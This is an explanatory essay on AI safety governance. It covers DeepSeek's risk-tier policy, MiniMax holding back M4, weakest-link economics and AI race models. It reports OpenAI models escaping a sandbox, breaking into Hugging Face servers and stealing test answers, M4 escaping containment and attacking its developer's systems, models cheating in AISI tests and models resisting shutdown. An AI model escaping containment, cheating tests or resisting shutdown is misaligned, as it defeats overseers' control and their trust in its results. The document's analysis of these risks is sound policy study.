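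The committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they will come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them. But the committee includes people from the product and operations teams, and nobody outside the company has a veto.

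DeepSeek must state in each new model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model. If it does this for every release, it will disclose more than the companies in the SemiAnalysis count usually did. But it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models, so outsiders may learn that a margin exists without being able to check it.

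### Thresholds that move with the market

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. In a given risk area, a model is in L1 if it is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, in L2 if it is at least as capable as that model but below the frontier, and in L3 if it is at or above the frontier.

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on cyberattack capability and doesn't release it for six months. The score is invented, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits.

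| Month | What rivals do | O | F | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing yet | 45 | 58 | L3 |
| March | A company releases a closed model that scores 75 | 45 | 75 | L2 |
| June | Another company publishes weights that score 64 | 64 | 75 | L1 |

In January DeepSeek could publish the weights only with a documented safety margin. By June it could publish them after a standard assessment, although they would be just as useful to an attacker.

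Something similar could have happened in 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model, but still well below the frontier. It belonged in L2 under DeepSeek's rule. A model slightly weaker than Kimi K3 but stronger than GLM-5.2 would also have been in L2 at the start of July. It would have moved to L1 a month later because Kimi K3's weights were public by then.

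There is a good case for comparing models this way. If attackers can already download a stronger model, a weaker one gives them little new, and by withholding it DeepSeek would give up the benefits of publishing for almost no gain in safety. DeepSeek counts among these benefits help for defenders, who can run an open model on their own computers and build security tools with it.

This argument works best for the drop from L2 to L1, and it assumes that an attacker with the stronger model would have no use for the weaker one. That could be false if the weaker one is much cheaper to run, as V4-Pro is relative to GLM-5.2.

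The drop from L3 to L2 is harder to justify. When a rival releases a stronger closed model, attackers cannot download it, so the open-weight release would be almost as dangerous as before. Defenders could use the closed model to repair flaws first, but DeepSeek's rule has no waiting period, so a model could drop a tier on the day a stronger one is released, before anyone had repaired anything.

Under the rule, publishing an L1 model cannot raise O, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open-weight model. If every developer followed the rule, the best freely available hacking ability would improve only after a red-line analysis. But if a developer without such a policy publishes a stronger model, O rises anyway, so DeepSeek's next model may face less scrutiny.

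Whether this matters depends on whether DeepSeek keeps its red lines fixed. If it does, a model in L2 or L3 has to meet the same standard however strong its rivals are, and only the L1 standard changes with the market. If the experts who judge the red lines also become more permissive as stronger models appear, the L2 and L3 standards change too. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening, because DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis.

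L3 might also rarely apply. V4-Pro, for example, would not have been in L3 for cyberattacks because it was too far behind the frontier at hacking. A company that stays a few months behind can publish increasingly powerful models without ever reaching L3, so L2's requirements will matter more in practice.

Similar rules exist outside China. An August 2025 framework on METR's website (METR, 2025) requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. The reasoning is also similar, in that protecting a model's weights does little good when anyone can download a better model.

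### Capability and tendencies

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek thinks systemic risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it, as well as its capabilities. For example, a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that often deceives them.

DeepSeek's tests measure what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well the precautions work, but the tiers compare only capabilities. A weak model that often resists being shut down could be in L1 for loss of control, while a stronger and better-behaved one would need the committee's approval. The standard assessment might still catch the weak model's bad behaviour, but the tier would not show it.

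Liu doubts that companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy was days old in early December 2026, so there was no record of it stopping a release. The first real test will come when the company badly wants to release a model that its own evaluators think is too dangerous.

### MiniMax holds back M4

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched its M4 model on the day DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax (2026) describes M4 as being at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it examined. The company made the model available online but did not publish the weights.

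According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), MiniMax plans to publish the model's weights after internal and external safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. It reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions.

Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that during training and testing MiniMax saw M4 break modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. M4 also found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It could combine several flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defences. The article appeared in Global Times,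 a Chinese state newspaper keen to present Chinese companies as responsible, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own systems.

Reducing abilities in the public version of M4 may help more than adding a filter, because the change could remain in the weights after release. However, users can undo the change if MiniMax only trained M4 to refuse certain requests. If M4 never learned a skill, or MiniMax removed it thoroughly, an attacker would have to train the model in that skill.

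Ma reports that only Chinese institutions will have access to the restricted abilities. Hospitals and software companies elsewhere would have to defend themselves with the reduced version or another developer's model. The precaution that may keep a dangerous tool from foreign attackers also keeps it from foreign defenders.

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse. So by December 2026, Chinese developers no longer simply published whatever they built, although most of these precautions were too new for anyone to judge how well they worked.

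### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of containment in the summer of 2026 happened at OpenAI, an American company with closed models and a published safety policy. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to leave their sealed test environment. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. From there they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and stole the answers to the test they were taking.

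Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

A closed model's safeguards often cannot distinguish an attacker asking about malicious code from a victim. Developers can partly solve this by approving trusted users. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says that some developers already give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Approval also takes time, so it may come too late for the victim of an attack in progress.

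The incident shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, and that a defender may be safer with access to several kinds of model. It does not show that weak safeguards are better overall, because the looser restrictions that helped Hugging Face examine an attack would also help somebody plan one.

It also shows a gap in precautions that focus on release. OpenAI had not released the models, so neither filters for the public nor the American government's voluntary pre-launch review was relevant. DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights would not have helped either. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the sandbox it works in.

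Chatham House concludes that knowing where a model was built, or by whom, is little help in deciding how to govern it. It cites AISI research from the same week, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. This is good evidence that models from different developers share this tendency, but weaker evidence about precautions, since two companies whose models cheat equally often may differ greatly in how well they contain those models.

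Concordia AI's monitoring also suggests that precautions against misuse and against loss of control can develop separately. The title of the report on the first quarter of 2026 in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter described safeguards against misuse as improving and safety against loss of control as stagnating.

Some American developers took precautions of the second kind in November 2026, when their models were still far from release. 刘 reports that OpenAI had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

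### Nationality, release method or distance from the frontier?

Nobody can quantify how much each of these three causes contributes, because there are too few developers and the causes mostly occur together. The most useful cases are the exceptions, where the causes occur separately. Different precautions seem to have different causes.

For safeguards against misuse, the release method probably matters most. An American company that publishes weights, as OpenAI and Amazon have done, gives up the same control as a Chinese one. As long as MiniMax keeps M4's weights to itself, it can monitor and patch the model much as an American company can with a closed one. Concordia's shutdown test supports this, although it did not measure misuse. It compared a single DeepSeek model with and without guardrails, so nationality and distance from the frontier could not have caused the difference between 12%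 and 40%. The result shows how much protection can disappear when a developer publishes the weights.

Nationality seems to matter more for what companies publish. At the end of 2025, developers in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had published frontier safety policies and no Chinese developer had, although some Chinese models were more capable. DeepSeek's policy narrowed this gap a year later. xAI and Z.AI had begun disclosing more at about the same time, so nationality was not the only influence. National rules also create some differences in the other direction, because China has requirements on labelling and incident reporting.

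How far a company is from the frontier helps to explain *when* it becomes cautious. MiniMax held back M4's weights after seeing the model break cryptographic schemes and escape from a sandbox. American developers had reached a comparable point earlier in the year, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made hacking far easier. If this explanation is right, other Chinese companies will tighten their rules as their models improve. But MiniMax and DeepSeek also have a commercial reason to hold back their best weights, since customers who cannot download a model must pay to use it online. Political pressure may also have contributed.

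Precautions against loss of control depend least on the release method, because the danger can arise before release. OpenAI kept its models closed and had a written policy, but the models still reached another company's servers. M4 could escape from a sandbox and attack MiniMax's systems before the company had published any weights. In both cases, the models were capable enough to escape the environment meant to contain them. Companies close to the frontier will meet that problem first, whichever country they are in.

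## Is the world only as safe as its least careful developer?

If nine developers contain their models well and a tenth does not, the tenth's model could still harm people anywhere. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese researchers wrote with contributors from several other countries, calls this the "barrel effect". A wooden barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. The report argues that because AI technology crosses borders, a gap in one country's regulation could grow into a global systemic risk.

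Weak rules in one country could make other countries less safe in several ways. Criminals could use a model from a country with weak rules to attack computers in a country with strict ones. Developers could also move their work to wherever the rules are lightest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this regulatory flight in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may also hold back their own safety measures if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones.

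The barrel is a loose comparison, though. To show that harm can cross borders, the World Internet Conference cites the computer outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. But CrowdStrike is American, so the outage shows how widely one company's mistake can spread, not what happens when a country has weak AI rules. A missing AI law adds little danger unless somebody can do something dangerous there, and a country without one may also have no developers and no large data centres.

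### Weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can stop others from benefiting. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits this definition. How much of a public good the world gets depends on how individual contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways they can combine, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied these to computer security.

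With a *weakest-link good*, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the eradication of smallpox as an example. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still exist. With a *best-shot good*, only the largest contribution counts. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country could deflect it for everybody, and would have good reason to do so even without help. With a *total-effort good*, contributions add up. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so no country can stabilise it alone.

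Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The effect of two extra units depends heavily on the kind of good and on which country provides them.

| Kind of good | Level at first | If the lowest contributor adds 2 | If the highest contributor adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total-effort | 16 | 18 | 18 |

Varian used a simple model to work out how much effort people would choose to make. Person i makes an effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit, and receives a benefit v_i if the system works. The person's expected payoff is

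P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the smallest, largest or total effort, depending on the kind of good. If F is the smallest effort, nobody gains by trying harder than the least careful person, because the extra effort costs something and changes nothing. The person with the lowest benefit relative to cost therefore sets the level for everyone.

This is less of a problem if everyone has the same costs and benefits. They can then reach the best level of precaution voluntarily, although they could also get stuck at a lower one, with each person waiting for the others to do more. But if they benefit equally and their costs differ, the best level depends on the average cost, while the level they choose depends on the highest. Adding people makes the system less reliable because it raises the chance that one of them finds precautions very expensive.

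The fix is not obvious. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), warns that a treaty may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link good, which requires every country's participation, because countries can refuse to join. Making one party pay for all the damage doesn't work well either. The others would be fully compensated if the system failed, so they would have no reason to be careful, and one of them would become the weakest link. Varian finds that it works better to set a standard of care and penalise only those who fall below it.

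### Which kind of good is AI safety?

Blomquist and colleagues apply all three categories to AI. They use the weakest-link category for unsafe development, which could endanger everyone no matter where it happens, much as a disease can spread from one country to the rest. They recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI.

Containing a dangerous model does look like a weakest-link good. If five developers each have a model that can help design a pathogen and four guard their weights, the fifth can still give everyone that capability by publishing its own, and the other four can't reverse that. But eradicating smallpox depended on every country because the disease could survive in any of them, while only a few developers can build a model that dangerous. Containment therefore depends on the least careful developer among those that have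 such a model. It can also be hard to tell in advance which developer that is, since the models that broke into Hugging Face came from a company with a published safety policy.

Safety research looks more like a best-shot good. If one laboratory found a reliable way to prove that a model would behave safely, every developer could use it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems like this one and making sure the solutions can spread.

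One objection is that a discovery protects nobody until developers use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. So research may be a best-shot good whose adoption is a weakest-link one. The asteroid comparison also fails because one successful deflection would end the danger, whereas a method that works on today's models may not work on next year's.

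Another objection is that developers may not want to share what they find. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable. A better understanding of how a model works, for example, could help a developer supervise and improve it. A government may not want a rival to have that knowledge. Testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to share because they reveal less about how to build a stronger model.

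Cyber defence looks most like a total-effort good, because millions of organisations have to secure their own systems and each repair removes one target. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes that governments require everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses a model to secure the systems they control.

But cyber defence also has elements of the other two. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot task, because one capable team can find it and write a fix for everybody. Installing the fix is a total-effort task. Inside a single company, security can be a weakest-link good, since an attacker may need only one badly protected machine to get in. A country that wants better cyber defence might therefore gain more from helping its hospitals install updates than from funding another team to look for flaws.

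### The arithmetic of ten developers

An example with invented numbers shows how much one careless developer can matter. Suppose that each of nine careful developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is one minus the chance that none does:

1 − 0.999^9 × 0.95 ≈ 5.9%

The joint chance of catastrophe falls to about 3.4% a year if the tenth developer halves its risk, but only to about 5.4% if the other nine all halve theirs. Even if the nine eliminated their risk, the chance would still be 5% a year.

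This only approximates a weakest-link good. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the joint chance would be 5% whatever the other nine did. Here the joint chance is close to the sum of the individual risks, and the tenth developer accounts for most of it because its risk is fifty times anyone else's. If the same total risk were spread evenly, at 0.59% per developer, the joint chance would be about 5.7%, and a developer that halved its own risk would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. The world is "only as safe as its least careful developer" when one developer is much less careful than the rest.

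The calculation assumes that a catastrophe at one developer doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe at another. This is probably false, because developers use similar methods and sometimes train models on each other's outputs, so several models could share a hidden flaw. But dependence between developers makes little difference in this example. The joint chance would be 5% if the nine caused catastrophes only in years when the tenth also caused one, and 5.9% if no two developers ever caused one in the same year.

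It matters much more whether one developer's carelessness makes the others less careful. If the nine responded to the tenth by relaxing their precautions until each had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint chance would rise to about 9.2%, even though the tenth had not changed.

### When careful developers respond to careless ones

Two leading developers take their competitors' behaviour into account in their safety policies. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace",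 though it says this has not happened yet.

The policy makes firmer promises in some situations involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them.

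The hardest case is a careless competitor that is as capable as Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it does not promise to. Not promising makes sense in Varian's weakest-link model, because extra care by Anthropic would achieve nothing. In the ten-developer example, extra care would still reduce the total risk, since the careful developers' own risks add almost a percentage point to it.

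OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises this clause for making OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities, when a competitor's carelessness could equally be a reason for more caution.

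The critics have a point about incentives, but the conditions matter too. As with DeepSeek's tiers, one more model may add little risk of misuse if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second developer with an uncontrolled model adds another chance for something to go wrong. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's change by the research group GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

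Companies can also copy good behaviour. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if that measure is significantly better than Anthropic's own and would cost no more to adopt. A developer that finds a cheap and effective precaution may therefore make its competitors safer as well.

### A careless developer with a weak model

The ten-developer example assumes that the careless developer's model could cause a catastrophe. If only stronger models could, that developer's carelessness adds nothing to the risk, and everyone's safety depends on the leading developers.

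For some dangers, a careless developer seems to add much risk only if its model is capable enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the threshold it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage. Kimi K3, released two months earlier, had failed at the hardest browser attacks. A careless developer with a model like Kimi K3 would therefore have added little to the danger for well-protected systems, but could still have added to the danger for small, weakly defended networks, which take less capability to harm.

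Anthropic expects the risk of AI systems sabotaging human control to arise first inside major AI companies, where the systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with evidence about their own safety. A company that has a much weaker model and makes little use of it in its own research would add very little to that risk.

Suppose now that a catastrophe requires a model above some level of capability. The nine careful developers are above it, and the tenth is below. The joint chance is then

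1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.9%

Halving the risk from the other nine developers cuts the total in half, while halving the tenth developer's risk doesn't change it. The advice is now the reverse of what it was, although every developer is as careful as before.

But the tenth developer will probably catch up. The table shows the joint chance of a catastrophe in the first year after the other nine cross the threshold. The lag is how many months later the tenth crosses it. From then on, the tenth developer causes catastrophes at a rate of 5% a year.

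| Lag | Chance of a catastrophe in the first year | If the tenth halves its risk | If the other nine halve theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 months | 4.6% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| None | 5.9% | 3.4% | 5.4% |

With these numbers, the careless developer's precautions matter more than the careful developers' only if the lag is shorter than about ten months. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, as the British institute estimates for hacking ability, the careless developer would account for most of the first year's risk. But the ten-month threshold depends on the invented risks. If the tenth developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to just over one month.

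A lag also only postpones the danger unless people use the time to prepare. If they don't, the yearly chance returns to 5.9% once the tenth developer catches up. OpenAI calls the lag a "defender's window". If defenders fix enough weaknesses before it closes, an equally capable model will do less damage when a careless developer has one, which raises the threshold for a catastrophe.

By the time a careless developer can build models that were dangerous last year, the leading developers may have built models that pose new dangers no one else's can. The newest risks then depend on the leaders' precautions, while older risks increasingly depend on whoever is least careful. The leaders also affect how long others lag behind, because careless users can get a capability immediately if a leading developer publishes its model's weights or a thief copies them.

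### Keeping the leaders accountable

Talk of shared global responsibility can make it easier for the most powerful developers to avoid their own, because a company that cuts corners on safety can point to others who are doing less. Blomquist and colleagues support broad cooperation on AI safety, but they insist that it must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and states, which have far more power than anyone else to make development safe.

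In the example with the twelve-month lag, only the nine leading developers can lower the risk at its source during the first year, so an agreement requiring equal effort from all ten would waste a tenth of that effort. With a shorter lag, a careless follower may deserve more attention, but the leaders can still help by guarding their weights and sharing tools that make precautions cheaper. In Varian's model, lowering costs for whoever finds precautions most expensive is a direct way to improve a weakest-link good.

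Accountability also depends on more than where risk could be reduced most. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is most vulnerable to plane crashes and the side effects of medicines, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear the main responsibility for preventing them. Mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability hold them to that responsibility. International climate agreements have a related principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but different ones.

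Leading countries can regulate their own developers without waiting for a global agreement. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear safety developed mainly through national rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States, which eventually contributed to international standards. AI may leave less time for national rules to shape international standards, which usually take years, because a careless developer abroad could catch up within months.

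## Is it safer for few or many actors to hold the most capable models?

Only the developers of the most capable models can prevent the newest dangers at their source, so it might be safest to keep the number of these developers small. But a very small group would then control a technology that everyone else depends on.

People already use models from many companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, examined OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers. The largest provider had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, was about 1,150, close to the 1,110 that nine companies of equal size would produce and far below a monopoly's 10,000. However, OpenRouter is only one platform, and the disagreement is about the most capable models, which very few suppliers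 may have even in a market with many.

### The case for few

Each additional actor that holds a dangerous model creates another place it could escape from and another copy of the weights for thieves to steal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he fears a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. These agents would be as misaligned as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Less severe incidents had already happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

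A developer with a secure lead can also take time for safety research without letting a less careful rival overtake it. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

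Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful leading company can improve how other companies behave. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks this "Race to the Top" works best when the careful company is ahead. He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

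A third argument is non-proliferation, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a model could help terrorists kill millions of people, governments would have the same reason to keep it from spreading as they have with nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation doesn't require a single holder. As Fudenberg and Koh explain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues also outline how the United States and China might keep each other in check by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. That works only while there are few holders with large, visible sites, because nobody could make the same threat against thousands of people with downloaded copies.

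The argument about time depends on how long the lead is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that a company racing to stay ahead makes its competitors race too, and points out that Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

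### The case for many

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from criminals, who could get comparable ones elsewhere. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and had open weights. If attackers will have strong models anyway, restrictions mostly take them away from defenders, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate.

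This argument is weaker for a new ability that only one or two closed models have, because a developer could give defenders access first.

Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. If AI systems could do their work, whoever controlled the best systems would need very few accomplices. A developer could also secretly train a model to serve one person, and every ministry that adopted the model would then be using a system that secretly served that person.

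Today's models cannot replace an army, so this danger is still speculative. But it doesn't depend on the present leaders having bad intentions, because a later manager could misuse the company's lead, or a government could take over the company. Several independent developers with models of similar strength could expose or resist such an attempt. This supports having at least a few holders, but it doesn't show that everyone should be able to download the best model.

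Openness also helps outsiders check developers' claims. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, whereas with a closed model they see only what the company allows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Having only a few rivals could therefore be less safe than it seems if they compete in secret.

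### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).

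A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish.

The maximum, μ, represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, the teams are almost equally skilled and the most reckless one wins, but if μ is large, a skilled team can be careful and still win.

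A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

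s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. When it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is greater than e. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

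| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them raises the risk in every column. Risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to take risks.

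Adding teams lowers the risk of disaster in one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model's results mostly favor having few teams, but any safe AI counts as a success in it, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else. Fear of that outcome affects the results only through enmity. A team that expects a victorious rival to dominate it will take more risks to win, so a believable promise to share power would make the race safer. When nobody knows any capability and μ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take no risks, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity can therefore help more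 than reducing the number of teams.

### What later models changed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. Precautions reduce careful teams' gains in each round, while careless teams move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. The disaster doesn't harm the careful teams, so the model fits a failed product better than a global catastrophe.

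*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or observe a moratorium. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and the loser 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, has much the same effect as enmity. In a simplified version, suppose that two equal countries each have an even chance of winning if both hold back, and that a country racing alone is certain to win but has a 15% chance of a disaster, which is worth 0. Holding back is then worth 1 − W/2 and racing alone 0.85. Racing alone is better only if W is more than 0.3, so even selfish countries would hold back if losing weren't too bad.

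Being behind may itself make a competitor reckless. This is the main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and it suggests that a leader who pulls further ahead could make its followers more dangerous. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and players in the experiment risked only their own position.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change how fast they advance at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader moves a chosen distance ahead and then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either behavior can persist, depending on what each firm expects the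 other to do.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that more information made the race riskier, because the teams in their model can't respond to each other, and learning that a rival is close only encourages them to gamble. When firms can respond, information also lets each one check that the other is holding back. Real developers can respond, so openness about capabilities is probably more helpful than the older model suggests.

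*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but everybody shares the added danger. In the model, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, not only the winner's.

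| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. Going from three laboratories to two reduces the danger much less than making all three follow one rule. A single laboratory would choose the same slow pace as three under the rule, because it would have no competitors and would bear all the danger. Concentration therefore helps most when only one holder is left, which is also when the risk of abuse of power is greatest.

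Gan's model also provides an unexpected argument for openness. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals would read them too. The model covers only catastrophic failures and loss of control, so it doesn't account for criminals who would benefit from the publications.

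### When one leader slows down

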